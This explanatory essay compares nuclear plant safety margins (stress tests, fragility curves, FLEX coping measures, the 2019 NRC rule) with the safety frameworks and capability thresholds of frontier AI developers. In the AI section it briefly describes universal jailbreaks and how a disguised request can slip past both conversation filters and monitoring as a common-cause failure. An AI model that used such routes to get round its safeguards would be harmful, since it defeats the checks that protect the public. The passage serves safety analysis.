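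The second complaint was that the assessors were not independent. Operators had an interest in showing that their plants needed no costly changes, and the regulators who checked their reports had approved those plants in the past. Wenisch and Becker expected that foreign experts, working in public for about three months, would find only obvious deficiencies. Regulators argued that the operator bears the prime responsibility for safety and knows the plant, while independent review by regulators and then by foreign experts guards against bias. The reviewers did publish the unflattering finding that few countries had followed the specification on natural hazards, but this only partly answers the critics, since anyone could see that omission by reading the national reports. ENSREG itself conceded that the short time made it hard for its reviewers to judge whether plants complied with their existing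 safety cases.

Wenisch and Becker also objected that no plant could fail the tests. The specification set no minimum distance to a cliff edge and no point at which a regulator should order changes or a shutdown. By contrast, the Reactor Safety Commission had defined a basic level of robustness and three higher ones for Germany's own national test. ENSREG held that a margin assessment is meant to find improvements. It had no authority to close a plant, though national regulators did, and nearly all countries reported new equipment or further studies. But people who heard "stress test" could reasonably expect a pass or fail result, which the exercise could not give.

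One of their less prominent objections may be the most serious for the method itself. They quote the Czech national report, which analysed a station blackout but assumed that there was no earthquake, fire or flood and that every other system worked correctly. ENSREG confirmed that adding further failures to the loss of power and cooling was outside its specification, although reviewers discussed their possible effect. So the coping times in the table are for plants that have lost electricity but are otherwise undamaged. At Daiichi the blackout came with wrecked pumps, flooded rooms, blocked roads and, a day later, explosions. The test required operators to take degraded surroundings into account, but a calculation of how fast water boils does not show how much longer a task takes in the dark among debris.

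Wenisch and Becker also doubted that margins could be compared between countries, because each country measured them from a different starting point. By their account, French designs were originally based on the strongest earthquake expected in about 500 years, and German designs on the strongest expected in 100,000 years. If a French plant and a German plant each have a reported margin of 50 per cent above the design earthquake, those figures give little indication of which plant is nearer to damage.

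### Guidance and follow-up after 2012

ENSREG's main remedy for that problem was a common method. It asked WENRA to write guidance on natural hazards, margins beyond the design basis and cliff edges. WENRA responded with new reference levels, which are safety requirements that its members agree to adopt, and with separate annexes on earthquakes, flooding and extreme weather.

WENRA's *Guidance Document Issue TU* (2020) extended these from natural hazards to man-made ones. Its requirements include the following:

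- Design-basis events should have a frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years.
- Every plant should withstand at least 0.1 g of horizontal ground acceleration, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, even if local earthquakes are weaker.
- Operators should extend their data beyond recorded and historical events, for example with geological evidence.
- The hazards to consider include accidental aircraft crashes, but malicious acts remain excluded.

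The third item addresses the gap in TEPCO's reasoning about the trench. WENRA asks operators to make reasonably practicable improvements so that any cliff edge is "sufficiently remote" from the design basis. It does not quantify "sufficiently" in that passage, so the operator and the national regulator have to decide. Adoption has also been uneven. Umweltbundesamt, the Austrian environment agency, judged that French requirements for natural hazards were not fully in line with WENRA's because France still derived its design earthquake by a deterministic method.

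ENSREG also relied on the periodic safety review, in which an operator re-examines the whole plant against current knowledge and standards, normally every ten years. European countries already required these reviews, and the peer reviewers credited them with many of the improvements they saw. They recommended that each review re-evaluate natural hazards and assess margins beyond the design basis. Daiichi illustrates the need for this, since its licence kept its original flood height for 45 years.

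Each country drew up a national action plan by the end of 2012, and 64 experts examined the plans at a workshop in Brussels in April 2013 (ENSREG, 2013). Follow-up has been uneven. The ENSREG page on the Czech Republic lists updates of its plan up to February 2022, and ASN has published a closing report for the French plan. Greenpeace (2021) followed up eleven plants in nine countries and noted that some countries had released no update since 2015. A 2013 Greenpeace review found that some operators had acted quickly without showing that the measures were sufficient, while others had begun thorough evaluations that would take more than a decade. NS Energy, a trade publication, pointed out that Greenpeace had picked 13 plants out of 145 without explaining why, so the proportions cannot be generalised.

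Later EU reviews covered some of what critics had found missing from the stress tests. The EU amended its nuclear safety directive so that regulators jointly review one topic at least every six years. The first review, in 2017 and 2018, covered the management of ageing, according to the European Commission. ENSREG chose fire protection for the second, and Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community, scheduled the national assessments and peer reviews for 2022 to 2024.

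### Measuring a margin with a fragility curve

"Safety margin is a fuzzy term", according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005). Some engineers use it to mean the distance from the calculated load to the regulator's limit, and others the distance from that limit to the point of failure. Since limits are deliberately cautious, a component can exceed one without failing, and the distance from limit to failure is what matters beyond the design basis.

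*Specification on the key features of efficient and integrated safety engineering process* (Linnosmaa, Alanen and colleagues, 2021) describes load and strength as probability distributions, and a component can fail where the two overlap. Measuring the strength distribution would require testing many copies to destruction, which is difficult and expensive even for simple equipment. Engineers therefore combine a limited number of tests with calculations and judgement.

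For earthquakes they usually express the result as a fragility curve, which plots the probability that a component fails against the severity of the shaking. The seismic methods that nearly half of the stress-test countries had not used are built on such curves. Three numbers define one:

- **Am** is the median capacity, the shaking at which the component is as likely to fail as to survive.
- **βR** describes randomness. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can differ in length and rhythm, so the component may survive one and fail in the other. Further study of the component does not remove this.
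- **βU** describes uncertainty about the component itself, such as the strength of its anchor bolts. Tests and inspections can reduce it.

Both β values are standard deviations of the natural logarithm of the capacity. A β of 0.25 means that a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the capacity by about 1.28.

Because the median capacity is itself uncertain, there is a whole family of curves, one for each level of confidence. On the curve that engineers can trust with 95 per cent confidence, the probability of failure at a shaking level a is

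P(a) = Φ( [ ln(a/Am) + 1.65·βU ] / βR )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The 1.65 appears because 95 per cent of a normal distribution lies below 1.65 standard deviations above its mean. To find the shaking at which this probability is 5 per cent, set the expression inside Φ equal to −1.65 and solve for a:

HCLPF = Am · exp( −1.65·(βR + βU) )

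HCLPF ("high confidence of low probability of failure") is the load at which engineers are 95 per cent confident that the probability of failure is below 5 per cent.

For a pump with Am = 0.8 g, βR = 0.25 and βU = 0.35, the two β values add up to 0.60, which multiplied by 1.65 gives 0.99. Since exp(−0.99) is about 0.37, the HCLPF is 0.37 × 0.8 g, or about 0.30 g. If the plant's design earthquake is 0.2 g, the pump has a margin of 0.10 g, a factor of 1.5. Its median capacity is four times the design value, but most of that difference cannot be relied on as margin.

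| Shaking | Probability of failure, best estimate | Probability of failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g (design) | Practically zero | 0.06% |
| 0.3 g | 0.004% | 5% |
| 0.4 g | 0.3% | 32% |
| 0.6 g | 12% | 88% |
| 0.8 g | 50% | 99% |

The gap between the two columns comes entirely from βU. If inspectors examined the anchor bolts and the uncertainty fell from 0.35 to 0.20, the HCLPF would rise to about 0.38 g with no change to the pump. If the uncertainty were 0.50 instead, the HCLPF would be 0.23 g, barely above the design level. Citing a generic margin, as many countries did, amounts to assuming a favourable value for a component that nobody has examined.

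The curve also shows how sharp a cliff edge is. Between a 5 and a 95 per cent probability of failure on any one curve, the load grows by a factor of exp(3.3·βR). With βR at 0.25 that factor is about 2.3, so the pump grows more likely to fail over a wide range of shaking. With βR at 0.05, an increase in load of about 18 per cent takes the component from almost safe to almost certain failure. Water at a doorstep behaves more like the second case. For extreme weather, the data needed for either kind of curve are often lacking, and ENSREG regarded probabilistic methods for such hazards as less developed than those for earthquakes.

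As a rough rule, the weakest HCLPF in a group of equipment sets the plant's limit if the plant needs every item, and the strongest sets it if any one item is enough. If either of two pumps can cool the core, and their HCLPFs are 0.30 g and 0.45 g, the plant's HCLPF is about 0.45 g. With two identical 0.30 g pumps bolted to the same floor, it is 0.30 g, so the spare adds almost no seismic margin. Linnosmaa and colleagues consider it generally unfeasible to combine separate deterministic margins into a single margin for a plant, and recommend a probabilistic analysis of the whole plant.

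At Daiichi's Unit 2 the peak shaking was 26 per cent above the design basis. A component with the pump's factor of 1.5 would have stayed below its HCLPF, if peak acceleration is a fair measure. But the factor alone does not determine whether a margin is large enough. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency explains that designers can require that no accident within the design basis exceeds a limit, but some scenario beyond the design basis always will, so the analyst has to ask how often that will happen. At two sites where shaking of 0.2 g comes once in 10,000 years, 0.3 g might come once in 20,000 years at one and once in 100,000 at the other, depending on the faults nearby. Over 40 years of operation, the chance of reaching the pump's HCLPF is then 0.2 per cent at the first site and 0.04 per cent at the second, even though the pumps and their margins are identical.

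## Flexible coping measures and how well they have been shown to work

Estimates of how often very rare extreme events occur are poor, as TEPCO's trial figure for large tsunamis suggests. An operator can instead plan for a loss of cooling from any cause. The fuel then needs water, some electricity for valves and instruments, and a way to get rid of heat. Staff with spare pumps and generators, and several places to connect them, can provide these after a flood, a tornado or an event that nobody had thought of.

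The United States built its main response to Fukushima on this reasoning. The industry's programme, FLEX (short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies"), grew out of plans that US plants already had for losing a large part of the site to explosions or fire.

### The three phases of Order EA-12-049

On 12 March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, issued Order EA-12-049. Every plant had to be able to cool its reactor cores and spent fuel, and protect its containment, for an indefinite time without its permanent alternating-current supplies. The NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2012) describes three phases:

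- In the initial phase, staff rely on installed equipment, such as batteries, steam-driven pumps and water tanks.
- In the transition phase, they connect portable pumps and generators that the plant keeps on site.
- In the final phase, they add equipment and supplies from elsewhere. The industry keeps shared equipment for this at two centres, in Memphis and Phoenix.

The phases have to overlap, because connecting equipment takes time and the estimates are uncertain. If the installed equipment lasts eight hours and staff need five to connect a portable generator, they must start within three, even if the shift manager hopes that the grid will come back. The NRC expects each plant to keep an up-to-date estimate of how long the initial phase can last, since a modification or a broken pump can shorten that time. If the event destroys the installed equipment, staff should go straight to the next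 phase.

The length of the initial phase varies widely. At Palo Verde in Arizona it is 36 hours, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International by employees of the plant's operator and of the reactor vendor Westinghouse. Plants can lengthen the initial phase by switching off less important equipment early to conserve battery power, or by fitting low-leakage seals to the pumps that circulate the reactor's water.

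### Quantities, storage, connections and drills

The order left most details to the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which published its guidance, NEI 12-06, in August 2012. The NRC accepted it, with clarifications, as one way to comply. An earlier article in Nuclear Engineering International, also by operator and vendor staff, explains how the guidance works. The planner assumes that every reactor on the site loses alternating current and normal access to its heat sink at the same time, whatever the cause. The planner then checks how five classes of hazard could hinder the response: earthquakes, floods, high winds, snow and extreme cold, and extreme heat.

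A site with N reactors must keep N+1 sets of equipment, so a site with two reactors keeps three. Suppose each set has a 5 per cent chance of not working, independently of the others. With only two sets, the chance that at least one reactor lacks a working set is almost 10 per cent. With three, it is 0.7 per cent. But the spare doesn't help if a single cause disables all three sets. If the event also has a 2 per cent chance of flooding the building where they are stored, the total rises to 2.7 per cent, most of it from the flood.

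Connections come in pairs, a primary and an alternate, and staff must be able to reach at least one by a route that passes only through earthquake-resistant structures. Palo Verde installed pairs for feeding the steam generators, adding water to the reactor, filling the spent fuel pool and supplying electricity at two voltages. Plants also rank their water sources in advance. Clean water eventually runs out, and dirty water can clog the steam generators, so engineers calculate how long staff have before they need filters.

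The guidance specifies an eight-year period for drills. It also calls for plants to check that staff can finish each time-critical task before the deadline given by that plant's cooling analysis.

FLEX equipment needs "reasonable protection" from natural hazards. The NRC's 2012 guidance accepted the industry's method for this while noting that it "does not purport to compute beyond-design-basis hazard levels". Although FLEX does not assume a particular cause for the blackout, someone still has to choose the flood height that the storage building should withstand.

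### The French hardened core and response force

France relied more on fixed equipment built to withstand more extreme events. In June 2012 ASN required Électricité de France (EDF) to define a "hardened core" for each plant, a limited set of equipment and arrangements meant to keep working in events far beyond the design basis, so that staff can prevent or slow a severe accident, limit large releases and manage the emergency. ASN set the earthquake level for the hardened core at 50 per cent above the plant's existing design earthquake, and at least as high as the shaking expected once in 20,000 years. The core includes an additional diesel generator for each reactor, another water source and a protected emergency centre. The extra diesels took longer than planned, and ASN moved the deadline from the end of 2018 to the end of 2020.

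EDF also created a rapid-response force, the Force d'action rapide nucléaire, with about 300 people based at four of its plants. Its teams train to reach any other EDF plant within about 12 hours and to supply water and power there within 24 hours.

The two countries' methods overlap, since the French force brings portable equipment and the first American phase uses installed equipment. French engineers choose a more severe earthquake or flood and make a few fixed items survive it. An installed diesel can start within minutes, without anyone dragging a cable through debris. But the more severe event becomes a new design basis with its own cliff edge, and a fixed generator cannot be moved if the damage is somewhere unexpected. American planners rely on a variety of spare sets and alternative connections, and their approach depends much more on the people on site. The French approach is clearly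 better suited to the first hour at the boiling-water reactors with the shortest coping times.

### The 2019 rule and the re-evaluated hazards

The NRC's orders had bound existing licence holders plant by plant, and the agency wanted to replace them with a general regulation. In 2012 it had also asked operators to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with current data and methods. The NRC staff's draft of that regulation, *Draft Final Rule—Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016), would have required operators to take account of the recalculated hazards in their FLEX plans. It also contained requirements for staffing, communications and drills.

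On 24 January 2019 the five commissioners voted 3–2 to remove all of these. The vote split along party lines, with Republicans in the majority, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. The remaining rule, 10 CFR 50.155, took effect in September 2019. It turned the requirements of the 2012 order and a companion order on measuring the water level in spent fuel pools into a general regulation.

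The majority relied on the NRC's Backfit Rule, which lets the agency impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if adequate protection of the public depends on it, or if it would bring a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2019), which records the decision, concluded that the orders already gave adequate protection and that no new information had changed this. It also found no basis for expecting that making staffing, training and drills mandatory would substantially increase safety.

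The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the published rule with its explanation, notes that the flood and earthquake recalculations used present-day methods, which identify the protection a new plant would need. These methods build in their own pessimistic assumptions, so a result above an old plant's design flood does not by itself make the plant unsafe. The agency would decide site by site whether a licence needed changing. The legal dispute centred on whether the 2012 order already required plants to cope with the recalculated hazards. Staff had argued in 2016 that it did, in which case the Backfit Rule was not an obstacle.

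Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. In a letter to two senators (NRC, 2019), Baran called the decision "a complete U-turn". He wrote that the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found the updated standards necessary for adequate protection, and that no commenter had questioned the need to protect FLEX equipment from the actual hazards at a site. Operators would now have to prepare only for flood levels that engineers had mostly calculated decades earlier, even though climate change was altering the hazard. Burns drew a parallel with the Fukushima accident, which he called "a direct result" of TEPCO and its regulator failing to act on new knowledge about natural hazards (Power Magazine, *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*).

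The published explanation supports Baran's account of the comments. It describes industry commenters asking the NRC to move the hazard requirement to another paragraph and allow more flexible ways of meeting it. The agency "agreed in part" and removed the requirement.

The gap between old and new hazard levels was large at many sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* reported that about two-thirds of US plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design. It cited the Palisades plant in Michigan, where the new flood level for intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the original design level. Power Magazine reported that the NRC had ordered 33 plants to do probabilistic analyses because their new earthquake hazard exceeded the design basis. These counts don't show how many plants have a cliff edge, which depends on where the water would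 enter and what it would reach.

Cost does not explain much of the change from the draft to the 2019 rule. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2016) put the draft's one-time, industry-wide cost at about $93.8 million, and the 2019 rule costs about $7.2 million. The difference is roughly 2 per cent of the more than $4 billion that the Nuclear Energy Institute said plants had spent on additional equipment. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* (2019), the NRC majority said that the mitigation order was sufficient and that nothing in the record indicated otherwise.

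The dissenters had the stronger technical argument. The final rule requires protection against natural events of the size that designers originally assumed. The permanent diesel generators are protected against events of the same size, so a flood high enough to disable them could also disable the FLEX equipment meant to replace them. FLEX exists to deal with such common-cause failures. Site-by-site reviews may have closed the gap at particular plants, and operators were free to go further than the rule, but the rule does not guarantee protection against larger events.

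### The rule since 2019

The rule was still in force in the spring of 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) reports that when the NRC decided to drop a separate requirement to design new reactors against aircraft impact, it argued that existing regulations, including 50.155, already covered the hazard, though some commenters disagreed.

Wider changes may follow. An executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months, until November 2026, to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a package covering almost every stage of a reactor's life. It has also proposed formal definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event", with guidance that uses fixed thresholds to sort events into categories. These definitions could change how 50.155 applies even if its text stays the same, because they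 would affect which events count as beyond the design basis.

### Evidence from drills and inspections

The best evidence that FLEX would work comes from checks that staff can finish the required tasks in time. According to the NRC's 2019 rule document, every operating US plant has done these checks, using timed simulator drills for control-room tasks and walk-throughs for work outside. The checks catch plans that cannot work, such as one that takes six hours when only four are available. But the walk-throughs are done on an undamaged site by people who already know their tasks.

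Drills held every eight years provide limited evidence that these measures would work. The rule also requires training, but a plant needs several crews to cover all its shifts, so a single drill may leave most of the staff without practice. Inspectors can confirm that a pump starts, that its hose fits and that the storage building stands above the design flood, but they cannot observe a crew connecting the pump after a tornado, while a second reactor is in trouble and the crew has not heard from their families.

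The checks also follow guidance that calculates the time available on the favourable assumption that the batteries survive. This leaves out one of the conditions that made the accident at Daiichi so hard to manage, the loss of instruments when the batteries flooded. Two NRC staff members formally objected in 2016 and wanted plants to assume the loss of direct current too. The agency answered that such a requirement would not improve safety substantially. It relies instead on contingency plans for staff to operate steam-driven pumps by hand and read instruments with portable meters, though it concedes that these meters cannot read every type of sensor.

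### Evidence from actual use

The March 2011 emergency is the closest thing to a field test of these measures. The portable pumps at Onagawa and the temporary cables at Fukushima Daini worked, but at Daiichi workers took a day to connect a power supply that an explosion then wrecked. None of these sites had a FLEX programme. Their crews had to improvise tasks that American crews can now plan in advance, so a prepared plant would probably need less time than Daiichi did. Onagawa and Daini had kept some power, which made the work there easier than in a full blackout.

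US plants have also found routine uses for the equipment. At Palo Verde, staff can set out portable equipment before a refuelling shutdown, when some of the installed equipment is out of service. The operator rates each safety function by colour. Orange means there is just enough equipment to perform the function, yellow means there is one backup and green means there are two. A portable pump can turn an orange condition yellow. Regular use gives staff practice and exposes faulty equipment, but staff have time to prepare, daylight and clear roads, which they may not have in an emergency. The scale also counts only the available equipment, so two conditions with the same colour can carry different risks.

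### Estimates of human reliability

Engineers estimate the chance that people will fail at a task by starting from a basic error rate and multiplying it by factors for the conditions. In SPAR-H, a method that the NRC published in 2005, the basic rate for carrying out an action is 0.001. The method multiplies this rate by 10 if there is barely enough time, by 5 if stress is extreme, and by 10 if equipment layout or working conditions are poor.

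For an imaginary crew connecting a generator in all three conditions, the product is 0.5. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with several bad factors, to keep the result below 1:

P = 0.001 × 500 / (0.001 × 499 + 1) ≈ 0.33

The crew would fail about one time in three. With five times as much time as the task requires, the time factor drops from 10 to 0.1. The stress and the poor layout remain, but the failure probability falls to 0.001 × 0.1 × 5 × 10, or 0.5 per cent. Extra coping time therefore gives people a chance to notice and correct mistakes as well as finish the task.

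These numbers are only a rough guide. The multipliers rest heavily on expert judgement, and the method's developers mainly had operators of installed equipment in mind, so it is less suited to tasks such as hauling hoses across a flooded site. Analysts who credit portable equipment with a failure probability of 1 per cent should be able to specify the conditions they assume.

### Removing a cliff edge or delaying it

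The fragility curve from the previous section also works for time. If staff typically need a time Td to connect the equipment and the plant can cope for a time Tc, the probability that they finish too late is

P(late) = 1 − Φ( ln(Tc/Td) / β )

where β describes how much the connection time varies. The table uses β = 0.4 and two typical connection times, one for a clear site and one for a site where debris and darkness double the work.

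| Coping time | Late, if connection typically takes 3 hours | Late, if it typically takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 24% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 0.7% | 24% |
| 36 hours | Practically zero | Practically zero |

If a plant can cope for 36 hours, debris hardly matters, and portable equipment removes the cliff edge in time. If it can cope for only four, the same generator stored in the same building might arrive too late even in good conditions, and better batteries or an installed pump would help more than a second generator.

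Equipment that arrives in time may still only delay the accident. A portable pump with a day's diesel postpones the cliff edge by a day, but cooling has to continue for as long as the nuclear fuel produces significant heat. The American order therefore requires supplies from outside the site, and the French force plans to bring its own. Relying on these supplies means assuming that roads, bridges or helicopters will be usable, which is doubtful after a regional disaster.

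How far portable pumps raise the cliff edge depends on where they are stored. The imaginary plant described earlier has a 6-metre sea wall. Pumps kept at ground level behind it would flood along with everything else, and the edge would stay at 6 metres. If the operator moves them to a building at 9 metres, and puts the connection points above 9 metres as well, the plant can survive a flood of up to 9 metres, provided that staff can get the pumps from the building to the connection points. A flood below 6 metres requires no action from them. Between 6 and 9 metres, the reactor's safety depends on whether they can move and connect the pumps before the coping time runs out.

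## What AI developers' own frameworks assume and what margin they state

The closest thing an AI model has to a design basis is the safety framework its developer publishes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, covers the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Most of these policies compare test results with capability thresholds.

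An AI developer can revise its framework on its own, whereas a reactor's operator needs the regulator's consent to change the design basis in its licence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that elects some of the directors. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, the latest being *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

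### The three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and automated AI research |
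| Assumed attacker | People with basic technical training; for novel weapons, a well-funded team | In biology, novices at High and experts at Critical | Varies with the level |
| Safeguards | Filters, access controls, attack testing and protection of the weights | At High, before deployment; at Critical, during development too | Protection of the weights and limits on misuse, some applied before a level is reached |
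| Alert level or buffer | No fixed buffer; the research threshold also counts expected progress | No separate alert level | Early-warning tests; "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain areas since April 2026 |
| Testing or reporting | A risk report every 3–6 months; extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | Automated tests of new models, with deeper studies where needed | Early-warning tests, repeated as models improve |
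| If safeguards are late or inadequate | Delay only in certain competitive situations; otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause | No deployment at High until the risk is low enough | Version 2.0 allowed for a halt to deployment or development |

The assumed attacker corresponds to the design flood, and in Anthropic's policy it changes with the threshold. For known weapons, the company worries about people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it worries about a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. It considers attackers backed by the most powerful states only at the threshold for automated research, where it recommends security at about "SL4". RAND, a US research organisation, defined this level, which is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable cyber forces.

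That recommendation, however, is for the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column and does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Its plans at this threshold include research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers and a complete log of its AI development, but they do not guarantee that such attackers would fail.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers covered by its security standard for the models then in question, excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the main danger was many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. This judgement about likelihood is plausible, but an insider who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model. The exclusion therefore leaves out a severe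 event because it seems improbable.

In October 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards for its stronger protections: access controls, filters during conversations, more thorough monitoring afterwards, and detection and quick repair of new jailbreaks. The plan is still on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). The last three layers all depend on a person or system recognising a dangerous exchange. If a disguised request looks harmless to both the filter and the monitor, that is a common-cause failure, and counting the layers overstates the protection.

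### How the early buffers worked

The first frameworks tried to quantify the margin in terms of effective compute. This combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in the training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase or three months, and Google DeepMind (2024) aimed for a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. A model can cross a threshold between tests, so the tests have to trigger early. Anthropic's first policy therefore set a sixfold buffer, meaning its tests were supposed to trigger at an ability that a developer would reach with one-sixth of the effective compute needed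 for the dangerous ability.

The remaining margin M is then

M = B / (I × G)

where B is the buffer, I is the growth in effective compute between tests, and G is any extra ability that the tests failed to bring out, expressed as an equivalent growth in effective compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units and the test triggers at 100. A model at 99 units passes. The next test comes at 396 units and catches the problem, with a factor of about 1.5 to spare. If weak elicitation hides ability worth a factor of 2, M is 0.75, and the model has already passed the danger point when the alarm sounds.

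The factor of 1.5 also amounts to a coping time, the time the developer has to finish and install stronger safeguards. In an example in Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so it would grow by a factor of 1.5 in about 2.2 months. If AI systems doubled the pace of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the coping time would fall to about 1.1 months.

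Reviewing the first year of the sixfold buffer, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish it. The company had relied on observations and rough predictions because its techniques could not produce confident ones. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

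### What replaced them

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one. It also lengthened the time limit between rounds of tests from three months to six. Testers now had to match the effort a likely attacker would make and estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.0 replaced much of this with risk reports, in which the company argues that the remaining risk is justified.

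Removing a number that nobody could verify was honest. But "sufficiently far away" resembles the general claims about margin that European reviewers criticised in the stress tests, since neither gives an outsider anything to check. A calendar-based reporting schedule also provides less assurance when progress speeds up. At Anthropic's example rate, effective compute would grow threefold in six months. At double that pace it would grow ninefold, which is more than the old buffer. The separate analyses that Anthropic promises for significantly more capable models would then have to cover the growth between scheduled reports.

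Anthropic has also become less sure that AI abilities grow smoothly. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A compute buffer would give little protection against such a change, because its formula assumes that ability rises steadily between the test and the danger point.

Google DeepMind moved from a compute interval to alert thresholds, which flag a model for closer assessment. Version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, distinguished a flagged model from one that had reached a critical level. The company reports that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated April 2026). Of the three, this is the closest to raising the sea wall before the design flood changes. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,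 an independent commentary, welcomed the new tracked levels and a tighter security standard, but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The margin must suit the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model's abilities may improve after the assessment, the assessment may miss something (through weak elicitation, for example), and attackers may get around or disable safeguards.

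That list covers most of what can go wrong in the formula above, and adds the failure of safeguards, which the compute buffers did not account for. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the duty as one to "quantify the safety margin". The Code does not set a figure or unit, so each developer has to choose one and defend it to the EU's AI Office. European nuclear regulators were similarly unspecific when they asked for cliff edges to be "sufficiently remote".

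### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

A buffer is useful only if somebody acts when a model reaches it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic removed that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and correcting shortcomings.

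In its place are three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay if necessary.
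- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for. It says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to.

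Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company stopped while others continued with weak protection, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is reasonable when several companies have similar models, because an attacker then needs only one unguarded model. It is weaker when one model is clearly more dangerous than its rivals, because that model's own safeguards then largely decide the outcome, though the first commitment would apply if the lead were large. The difficult cases are in between, when a company is a few months ahead and has to decide whether that lead is "significant".

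Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defends the same position more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants to slow development, and proposes legislation with tests, audits, resident outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, counts the lost pledge among Anthropic's failures in a list that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

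### "Cannot rule out" as a margin

Since 2025, developers have instead mostly obtained their margin by treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold once they can no longer rule that out.

Anthropic did this first with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore switched on stronger protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a web browser and other software, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High capability in cybersecurity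 on similar grounds.

The reasoning is close to that behind the HCLPF, the load at which engineers have high confidence that a component will survive. Testers act on the pessimistic end of their uncertainty rather than on their best estimate. Real thresholds are written in words, but suppose ability were measured on a scale, with the threshold at 100 and a typical test error of 10 points. A developer that adds stronger safeguards unless it is 95 per cent confident that a model is below 100 would have to add them at any score above about 83.5. A model whose true ability is exactly 100 would then trigger them 95 per cent of the time.

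The rule also lets a developer with more accurate tests wait longer before acting. If the test error fell to 5 points, the developer would not have to act until the score reached about 92. Because the uncertainty sets the size of the margin, nobody needs to predict how ability grows with compute.

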